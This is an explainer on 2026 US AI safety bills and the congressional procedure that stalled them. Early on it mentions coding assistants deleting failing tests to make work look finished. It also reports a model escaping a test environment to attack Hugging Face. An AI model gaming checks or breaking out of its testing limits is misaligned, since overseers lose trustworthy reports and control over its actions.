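An administration might use such a power to punish a company it disliked, and the bill's broadest trigger, a model pursuing a goal that nobody intended, would make this easier. Current models sometimes do this, for example when a coding assistant deletes a test that its program keeps failing so that the work looks finished. An official who wanted a reason to act could therefore probably find one at any large developer. The order also has no expiry date, unlike FRONTIER's.

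A company would first appeal to the same department. It would have two days after receiving an order to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout.

Lieu argues for the bill by saying that the government already shuts models down using laws written for other purposes. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the bill, an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a court might well find that a deleted test did not justify closing a product with millions of users. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for the secretary's answer. FRONTIER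 would at first allow only constitutional claims.

These protections are better than what Anthropic had under export law, but they apply only if the government acts under the bill. An administration could still turn to export law again, whereas FRONTIER would close off other routes for dealing with imminent catastrophic risks. The two bills would also give similar emergency powers to different departments. If Congress passed both as introduced, a company could argue that FRONTIER barred some of Homeland Security's orders.

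#### The incidents behind the bill

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two recent cases, the Anthropic shutdown and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text doesn't fit either case well. The government was concerned about how good Anthropic's models were at hacking, but a dangerous capability is not a covered incident until the model does something. Under the bill, the department could have required Anthropic to have a switch, but it could not have ordered the company to use it because of the models' hacking ability alone.

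The OpenAI case began in a test, and the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could argue that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment. However, the bill covers only companies that sell access to a system and earn large revenues from it. A model still in testing has no paying customers, so its developer may have no duties for that model. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably also fall outside the definition, because it does not sell access. The department would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but a wider definition would not enable anyone to stop copies that had already been downloaded.

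### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence, which Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first covers systems that outperform human thinking across most fields or tasks. The second covers systems that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

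Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold than the bill later did. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Articles from early September may therefore describe a wider ban than the bill does. Either version would need a test of what counts as human performance, and people differ greatly in what they can do.

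The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and FRONTIER. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no end date, so delays by the president or Senate in filling the department's posts would prolong it. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

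The new department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the September summary calls the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

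Sanders and Casar argue that they are holding the companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes pledges by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the industry, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone.

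#### Whether the ban covers models already on sale

Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

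*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November, argued that the ban would outlaw the leading models now in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the banned list. Reason also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

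Casar came closest to answering this two months earlier, when he said at the bill's launch that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That is a fair description of the pause, which has a computing threshold, but it doesn't address the list of precursors, which depends on what a system can do. A chatbot that can deceive a user has a listed trait, and so may a small model that someone has downloaded to a laptop. If so, the word "possess" in the bill would make the laptop's owner a violator. The bill would therefore cover downloaded copies, which a shutdown switch can't turn off.

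The sponsors could reply that they intend to cover current models, since they think the companies have already lost control of them. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company might keep a model after removing the banned traits. But a model's skill at AI research is largely the same skill that makes it useful to programmers, so removing one and keeping the other would be hard. Reason's criticism therefore holds for the bill as written. A narrower list of banned traits, or a threshold for how strongly a system must show each one, would answer much of it.

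### Whether a short bill is easier to pass

The AI Kill Switch Act is 15 pages long, while the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, was 269. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act, according to Roll Call (2026). The table of contents published by the Office of Sen. Blackburn begins with a duty of care for chatbot developers, then lists Labor Department reports on jobs and the repeal of Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

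Each of these subjects brings in more agencies and committees. The Lieu–Moran bill gives one existing department the main role and requires it to consult two other officials. Because the bill amends the Homeland Security Act, the House would most naturally refer it to the Homeland Security Committee, perhaps with a second referral to Energy and Commerce. A House version of Blackburn's draft would probably go to at least Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Education and Workforce. The difference is smaller in the Senate, which normally refers even a long bill to one committee.

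The Sanders–Casar bill is comprehensive, although its title suggests a single ban. It would create a cabinet department, add crimes and direct foreign policy, so several House committees could claim jurisdiction over parts of it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, endorsed the Lieu–Moran bill but not the Sanders–Casar bill, and said it preferred "a more measured approach".

A short bill also gives opponents less to attack. The Lieu–Moran bill would leave state AI laws in place, except that it would exempt companies' confidential reports from public records laws. Long drafts have had more trouble over state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes critics who called one bipartisan draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" that blocked responsible state laws. A bill that goes to one committee and has few disputed clauses should have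 an advantage late in a Congress, when leaders have little floor time.

The record from 2026 gives only weak support to this idea. Kennedy's bill imposed a single duty and left the government out of the decision to shut a model down, yet one senator stopped it. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance. The Lieu–Moran bill had bipartisan sponsors, and 86 percent of voters in a poll supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the bill had not become law by 3 December. Any Senate companion would probably go to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which Paul chairs.

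Short bills also leave less room for bargaining. The June draft offered companies relief from state laws in return for federal oversight, but a bill that only requires a shutdown switch offers them nothing similar. A short bill is most useful when its sponsors already have broad agreement and need to save time, or when they can attach it to a larger bill.

Casar now favors a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and thinks some Republicans might support it. Shortening S. 5493 would not be enough to produce one, because that bill uses the term once and never defines it. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code for the next model, so the new bill would have to specify how much of that work a person must still do.

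## Committees: which bills get a markup

A short bill may go to fewer committees than a long one, but either needs a chair willing to put it on the agenda. In June and July 2026, the House Science Committee approved eleven AI bills, none of which would require companies to test models, apply for licenses or install shutdown switches. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the most advanced models, was waiting in another committee. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee was helping to write an AI safety bill, but he said in late September that any markup would have to come after the election.

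### Which committee gets an AI bill

The rules of the House and Senate list the subjects each committee handles, such as interstate commerce, criminal law and scientific research. Neither list includes artificial intelligence. The parliamentarian of each chamber, a nonpartisan adviser on its rules, therefore has to match the parts of an AI bill to older subjects, and several committees can claim jurisdiction over the same bill.

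| Part of a bill | House committee | Senate committee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companies that sell across state lines | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Audits under H.R. 9925 |
| Technical standards and CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | CAISI's budget in the June 2026 draft |
| Research and testing at the Energy Department | Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources | Model testing under S. 2938 |
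| Crimes and lawsuits | Judiciary | Judiciary | Prison terms in S. 5493 |
| Civilian cybersecurity | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Military use of AI | Armed Services | Armed Services | The annual defense authorization |

Overlapping jurisdictions cause more trouble in the House, which sends a bill to every committee with a claim to it. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced an AI bill, H.R. 5388, in September 2025. It went to the Science Committee and 11 others, including Small Business and Veterans' Affairs, and congress.wiki, an unofficial tracking site, lists no progress since the referral. The Senate normally sends the whole bill to one committee, but more than one may want it. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, would regulate AI companies through the Energy Department,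 so both Commerce and Energy and Natural Resources could argue for taking it.

Drafters can use a bill's wording to steer it to a particular committee. The official title of H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, includes "in interstate and foreign commerce", which nearly matches the House rules' description of what Energy and Commerce handles. The referral of 23 July 2026 lists that committee first, which gives it the main responsibility. The Science Committee has a secondary referral for a period that the Speaker will set later, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). The bill was still pending in Energy and Commerce on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

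A committee can act on a bill referred to it but doesn't have to. If the chair refuses to hold a markup, a majority of the committee can call a special meeting under the rules of either chamber. Since the chair's party has the majority, some of its members would have to defy the chair. On the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, the 13 Democrats would have needed two of the 15 Republicans to join them.

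Sponsors can also appeal past the committee chair to congressional leaders, who can take a bill to the floor without a committee's approval, as House leaders did with the 2023 debt ceiling bill. In September 2026, almost a year after introducing S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their argument that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House leaders had a strong reason to pass the debt ceiling bill, though, whereas Speaker Mike Johnson was saying in September 2026 that the AI industry could regulate itself.

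### The eleven House bills

None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June and H.R. 9326, on technical standards for AI and other technologies, on 21 July, according to the American Institute of Physics record *Utilize Standards for All (USA) Act of 2026* (2026). These are very probably the same eleven, since the number matches. The June votes in the table come from the markup record of the House Science Committee Republicans. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI.

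| Bill | Main purpose | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Voluntary program for reporting and tracking AI flaws | 29–0 |
| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | Voluntary templates for documenting models | 35–0 |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Train people to build and evaluate trustworthy AI | 35–0 |
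| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Research and standards for tracing digital content | 35–0 |
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Shared computing power and data for researchers | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Voluntary guidelines on federal data for training AI | 29–0 |
| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act | Scholarships and training | 33–0 |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
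| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Better measurement of data centers' energy and water use | 34–1 |
| H.R. 9326, USA Act | US leadership in international technical standards | Approved 21 July |

Only H.R. 9363 has much to do with catastrophic risk. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it a basis in law, so that a future Commerce Secretary could not simply close it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added by voice vote a requirement that the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. Casar wants to ban this process and SAFE would let CAISI limit it, but H.R. 9363 would only have the center study it.

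The bill on flaws could also matter, since a dangerous model may first show warning signs in small failures, but the bill's database would contain only what companies chose to report. The office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, describes the package more favorably, saying it includes provisions she led on frontier AI safety. One of her amendments added research on explainability and interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does, to H.R. 9363. Another supports independent testing through the workforce bill. Both could help a future regulator find people and methods, but neither imposes requirements on developers.

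The FRONTIER Act was not among the eleven. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after the second markup, and it was still pending in committee seven weeks later. The subheading of Saxena's article could suggest otherwise, because it mentions a measure on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, which fits FRONTIER well.

Jurisdiction explains much of its absence. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER combined new rules for frontier models with provisions on CAISI and research computing, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte had separate bills on CAISI and research computing, which the Science Committee could approve without waiting for other committees. The rules for companies had to go through Energy and Commerce. By July, the House was considering the testing center and the duties of the companies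 it tests in separate bills, on different schedules.

#### How the chair kept the votes unanimous

The Science Committee's votes suggest strong agreement partly because its chair, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, had postponed or kept out some disputes. One was over CAISI's funding. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, twice the amount Congress had allowed it for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also proposed lifting a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Babin said he supported more money but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress, and he promised to work on the figure later. Obernolte withdrew both amendments.

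Babin had a reasonable case for waiting. Nobody at the markup knew what CAISI's new tasks would cost, and an authorization only permits spending, so the center would still need money from a spending bill. But the delay meant the committee approved a list of responsibilities that the bill's sponsor thought the center could not afford. Obernolte expected to have a better number when the bill was ready for the floor.

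The other dispute concerned data centers. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how their energy and water use affects nearby communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered her amendment, though she didn't know whether the threat came from Babin or his staff. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea. Rivas did not offer the amendment. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists it as withdrawn, along with another of hers on the school literacy bill. The Republicans' record omits both.

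A threat of this kind works because the minority's own members often have bills on the list. Democrats had sponsored several of the ten bills or written their substitute texts, and they would have lost a bill in exchange for debate on an amendment that the majority could vote down. The office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the day a win in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026).

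Bills like these also win approval easily because few companies have a reason to lobby against them. The committee oversees research agencies and NIST, a standards body, so most of its AI bills provide funding or ask NIST for voluntary guidance. Its eleven approvals are therefore weak evidence that the House was ready to regulate AI developers.

Committee approval doesn't take such bills very far either. Axios (2024) reported that the same committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024, including the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act. Both expired with that Congress and needed new markups in this one. The committee finished with them almost three months earlier in the year this time, but neither had reached the floor by 17 September. The vote on a shared computing program for academics was 29 to 0, so opposition to it can't explain much of the delay. Lack of floor time is the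 better explanation for low-conflict bills.

### The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz talks

Senators Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating the main Senate draft. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and chooses which bills it marks up, while Thune, as majority leader, decides which bills the Senate takes up. Klobuchar could bring Democratic votes. Cruz and Thune could have made room for the draft on the agenda, so it needed more than that to advance.

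They also based the 2026 draft on an existing bill, the Thune–Klobuchar AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which the Commerce Committee had approved in July 2024. At the same markup, the committee approved a bill to put CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, into law, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar had sponsored together (Axios, 2024). The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent. It became law in May 2025, after its sponsors reintroduced it in the new Congress, so the two senators had already shown that they could pass a narrow AI bill.

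*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that senators might introduce their new bill as early as the following week. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), published the next day, predicted a "rocky road ahead" because senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, but still called the draft the most likely vehicle for action that year. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had already posted her concerns on X on 9 September, before either article came out.

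The negotiators were still debating basic terms on 11 September, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). By 15 September their public comments were guarded. Thune told reporters the bill was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote and mentioned both the lack of a solution and the tight schedule. Cruz said his committee was working hard toward a possible AI markup, and added, "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

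Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) spoke to both Cruz and Klobuchar, and reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so any markup would have to be in the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Nineteen days after the report that the senators might introduce a bill within a week, it was unclear whether they could do so before the election.

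#### What the committee marked up instead

Cruz's committee did meet during those weeks, and on 16 September it voted 18 to 10 to approve his own bill on "jawboning", meaning pressure by government officials on private companies to suppress speech. If officials used coercion to suppress someone's speech, the bill would let that person, and the broadcaster or platform that carried the speech, sue the agency or employee responsible. It would also require the government to keep a public database of its communications with broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

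Cantwell thought that the bill could hinder AI safety work. It exempts communications that are part of an investigation or enforcement under federal law, but no federal law sets safety standards for AI models. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. Because the request would not be enforcing any federal law, the employee could be violating the bill and could be sued. She offered an amendment that would, among other changes, have removed the references to AI providers, but the committee rejected it 15 to 13. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on the issue after the markup.

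Her example is a fair test of the bill, because federal agencies were already dealing informally with AI companies. A court might not treat a request like that as coercion, so an official who only asked might well be safe. But an agency lawyer advising on the risk would probably tell staff to ask less often. The committee had not been able to agree on an AI safety bill, and the bill it did approve might make it harder for agencies to work informally with AI companies instead.

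The markup also suggests that the lack of a deal with Democrats, and not just a lack of time, held up AI legislation in the committee. Three Democrats joined the Republicans to make 18 votes, so the Republicans had 15 of the committee's 28 members and could have approved an AI bill alone. Cruz had enough control of the agenda to promise Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that a related bill of his would be on the list for the next markup. But Cruz needed Democratic support because a Republican-only bill would have fallen short of 60 votes on the Senate floor.

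The comparison is imperfect because the jawboning bill had a finished text and a Democratic cosponsor, Ron Wyden of Oregon, while the AI bill had neither a public text nor a settled answer on who would test models. The disagreement stopped the AI bill, and the calendar lengthened the delay. If the talks had stalled in March, the negotiators could have taken a few more weeks and gone to committee in April. Because they stalled in September, with an election recess coming, the same few weeks meant missing every markup date before November.

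### Proposals for a committee on AI

On the day that Everett and Gold reported the standstill, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. He argued that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate its policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A chamber creates a select committee for a particular purpose, usually outside its list of permanent committees. Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, had already suggested a bipartisan one for the House. Solender reported that by mid-September Lieu had privately proposed to Democratic leaders that they create it if their party won the chamber.

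Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the proposal for a Senate select committee on AI became part of the contest to lead the new majority. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and asked them to consider a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with AI. He also wanted the next leader to have a plan on the first day for third-party evaluations and for cyber and biological risks, and to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement.

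The case for such a committee is that no existing committee handles all of AI policy. The SAFE draft, for instance, combines Commerce Department evaluators with new liability rules, so the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Judiciary Committee could each claim part of it. One panel with its own technical staff could examine the whole text and notice where the parts conflict. It would also keep working on AI when a permanent committee was busy with other business. This argument is stronger for Lieu's House version than for Hickenlooper's Senate version, since the Senate already sends most bills to one committee.

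Hickenlooper also argued, on more partisan grounds, that constant attention to AI would help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust" on the subject. That aim may be good politics, but it would give Republican senators little reason to join the committee, and an AI bill would still need some of their votes.

Van Hollen replied on 23 November with a three-part plan (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, set up a bipartisan joint House-Senate committee, and strengthen existing committees' oversight of the industry. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favors a joint panel, mainly to address the danger of automated AI research. A joint committee could help the House and Senate start from the same text. It might also suit existing committees better, because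 most joint committees study a subject and leave bills to others.

Existing committees have an obvious reason to oppose a select committee that could write AI bills, because they would lose some of their most important work. Cantwell, who has her own framework for an AI law, is in line to chair Commerce in the new Senate and would lose the subject just as she gained control of the agenda. The objection has some merit, since Commerce already oversees NIST and has marked up AI bills since 2024, whereas a new panel would need members, staff and rules before its first hearing. Hickenlooper tried to answer it by saying that a select committee could "complement" the others.

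How well the committee could do that depends on whether it could mark up bills, which he does not specify in his letter. The Senate's intelligence committee is a select committee that can mark up bills. The House's select committee on competition with China, created in 2023, can hold hearings and make recommendations but cannot approve a bill. An AI committee with only those powers would not threaten existing committees' jurisdiction, but its proposals would still need a markup from those committees' chairs.

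In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee on the federal deficit and guaranteed any bill it approved a prompt vote in both chambers, with no amendments and no filibuster. The committee's twelve members, six from each party, failed to agree on a bill by the November deadline, so neither chamber held a vote.

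## Getting a vote in the House and the Senate

In 2011 Congress promised the deficit committee's bill a prompt vote in both chambers. Congress has made no such promise for AI bills, so each one needs someone to give it floor time. A senator can ask to pass a bill immediately, but one objection blocks the request, and the alternative takes 60 votes and often more than a week. In the House, the Speaker can usually prevent a vote on a bill. In September 2026, two senators asked to pass AI safety bills immediately, and both requests failed the same day.

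### Unanimous consent and holds

Senators can debate most bills for as long as they like, and a simple majority can't stop them. The Senate would pass very little if they all used that right, so it does most of its work by setting its rules aside by unanimous consent. A senator asks for consent to pass a bill, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill passes without a debate or a count of votes. The ordinary rules apply if even one senator objects.

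Party leaders normally find out about objections in advance through a process called the hotline, in which their staff ask senators' offices whether anyone has a problem with a bill. A senator who does can place a hold on it, which is a request that the party leader object on the senator's behalf. The Senate's standing rules don't mention holds, but the majority leader usually won't ask for consent on a bill that has one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). A hold can therefore stop a bill without anyone speaking against it in public.

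Since 2011 the Senate has tried to make holds less secret. Under a Senate order, S.Res. 28, a leader is supposed to honor a hold only if the senator puts it in writing, allows the leader to object in the senator's name, and submits a notice for publication within two days of session. If the senator never submits the notice and the leader objects anyway, the Senate's calendar names the leader as the source of the hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate*. These rules don't apply to a senator who objects in person on the floor, as Rand Paul and Ted Cruz did in September.

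Senators also use holds to bargain over unrelated bills. On 29 April 2026, one senator complained that 99 senators supported his "Spy Fridge" bill and only Paul was blocking it. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows him offering to drop his objection to Paul's bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, if Paul dropped the hold.

### Passing a contested bill, day by day

To pass a bill over an objection, the majority leader usually has to win two votes to end debate, called cloture votes, because senators can filibuster both the motion to take up the bill (the motion to proceed) and the bill itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes the steps, which are the same each time. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, and the Senate votes on it on the second day it meets after the filing, so a motion filed on Monday gets a vote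 on Wednesday. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. If the motion passes, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours, including the time spent on roll calls.

Suppose the majority leader starts on a Monday, the Senate meets every weekday at 10 a.m., and the 30 hours run overnight. The Senate holds cloture votes about an hour after it convenes.

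| Day | What happens | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Leader moves to take up the bill and files for cloture on that motion | None |
| Tuesday | Waiting day; the Senate can do other business | None |
| Wednesday | Cloture vote at about 11 a.m.; 30 hours begin | 60 |
| Thursday | The 30 hours end at about 5 p.m.; the Senate votes to take up the bill, and the leader files for cloture on it | Simple majority |
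| Friday | Waiting day | None |
| Monday | Second cloture vote at about 11 a.m.; 30 hours begin | 60 |
| Tuesday | The 30 hours end at about 5 p.m.; the Senate votes on passage | Simple majority |

The bill passes on the seventh day of session, eight days after the leader started. Opponents who have lost a cloture vote often see little point in using all their time, and if they gave it up in both rounds, the Senate could finish by the first Friday. The process would take longer if the clock stopped overnight, which it does unless the Senate stays in session or all senators agree to let it run. At ten hours a day, each 30-hour block would take three days, and the final vote would slip to the second Thursday.

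Changing the text adds time. If the sponsors replace the whole bill, which is likely while the text is still under negotiation, they may need cloture on the replacement as well. The leader can file both motions on the same day so the waiting periods overlap, but opponents can use another 30 hours. If the House then amends the bill, the Senate has to agree to the House's changes, and senators can filibuster that too.

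The Senate can work on other business during the waiting days, but once it has voted for cloture, it needs unanimous consent to do so, according to a separate Congressional Research Service note on nominations. A leader who insists on passing one contested bill may therefore give up as much as 60 hours of floor time to the two 30-hour blocks.

As a middle option, senators can agree by unanimous consent on a schedule for a bill instead of on its passage. In July 2014 the Senate did this for H.R. 5021, a highway funding bill. The agreement allowed one hour of debate on each of four amendments and two hours on the bill, and it required 60 votes for each amendment and for passage. It limited debate to six hours, when debate could have lasted more than a week, while keeping the 60-vote threshold that protected opponents. A similar agreement could let the Senate debate an AI bill and vote on it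 in an afternoon. But every senator has to accept the agreement, and a senator who expects delay alone to kill the bill has little reason to do so.

A single objection can matter much more late in a Congress. The majority leader has more bills than days and tends to choose the ones that nobody will fight over. The Congressional Research Service notes that time pressure grows as adjournment approaches, so even a threat to filibuster gives a senator leverage over all but the most important bills. An objection in March of the first year might take up a week that the Senate can spare, but the same objection to the same bill in December of the second year could keep it from passing, even if 70 senators would vote for it.

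Even with more time, a bill still needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party. A bill supported by every Democrat and both independents needed 13 Republicans.

### Kennedy's request on 16 September

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican behind the AI Emergency Button Act, was unsure whether anyone would object to his request for unanimous consent, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on the morning of his attempt. He thought a kill switch was the only AI idea the Senate could pass soon. Anything larger "would be impossible", he said, certainly before the midterm elections and probably in the lame-duck session too.

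Kennedy made the request that Wednesday evening. Paul objected that such a broad mandate could reach AI in every part of the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He offered instead to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, according to The Express Tribune. Kennedy declined because another study could mean more delay. Paul's objection blocked the bill, as *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reported at 7:18 p.m.

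Paul gave reporters a second reason the next day. He said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a Fox News report. He said Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it.

The prescription example is a drafting problem that is fairly easy to fix. The $100 million computing threshold in the House's Lieu–Moran bill would exclude most medical software, and Kennedy could have added a similar one. Paul's complaint about the process is harder to dismiss, because unanimous consent would have imposed a new requirement on a large industry with no amendments and no recorded vote. But as chair of the committee that would probably handle a kill switch bill, Paul could have partly remedied this by calling a hearing on one at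 any time.

In theory, the Senate also had time to go around him, since there were 11 weekdays from Kennedy's request to the end of September and the schedule above takes seven. Majority Leader John Thune would have had to bring the bill to the floor, clear most of two weeks for it and find 60 votes. Kennedy didn't think the votes were there, at least on his own side. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything", he told Fox. The House was also about to leave for six weeks, so a bill that passed the Senate in late September would have waited until after the election.

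### The AI Safety Board request on 29 September

Senators Mark Warner of Virginia and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on 24 September. It would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to enforce technical standards and examine new models before release. Warner told reporters that he would ask for unanimous consent that afternoon. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing", he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He made the request on 29 September, when the bill still had no number.

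In support of this request, Warner told the Senate that he had made the bill "as pared down as possible" and that he hadn't met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Schatz argued that companies approaching some of the largest stock market listings in history could not be trusted to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also supported the request before Cruz objected. The exchange took up part of one day's session, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported it online by early evening.

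Cruz thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges", which could mean courts or outside assessors. He said a federal law also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, which Warner's bill did not do to his satisfaction. He warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" and said a strong bill needed both parties. He added that he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

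More time could have resolved only some of these objections. A hearing and a markup would have dealt with the complaint about haste, and Cruz could have scheduled both as chair of the Commerce Committee. But the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold reported that morning that the negotiators might not introduce a bill before the election. Cruz also objected to the board's powers and to the bill's treatment of state laws, and Warner could have met those objections only by writing a different bill.

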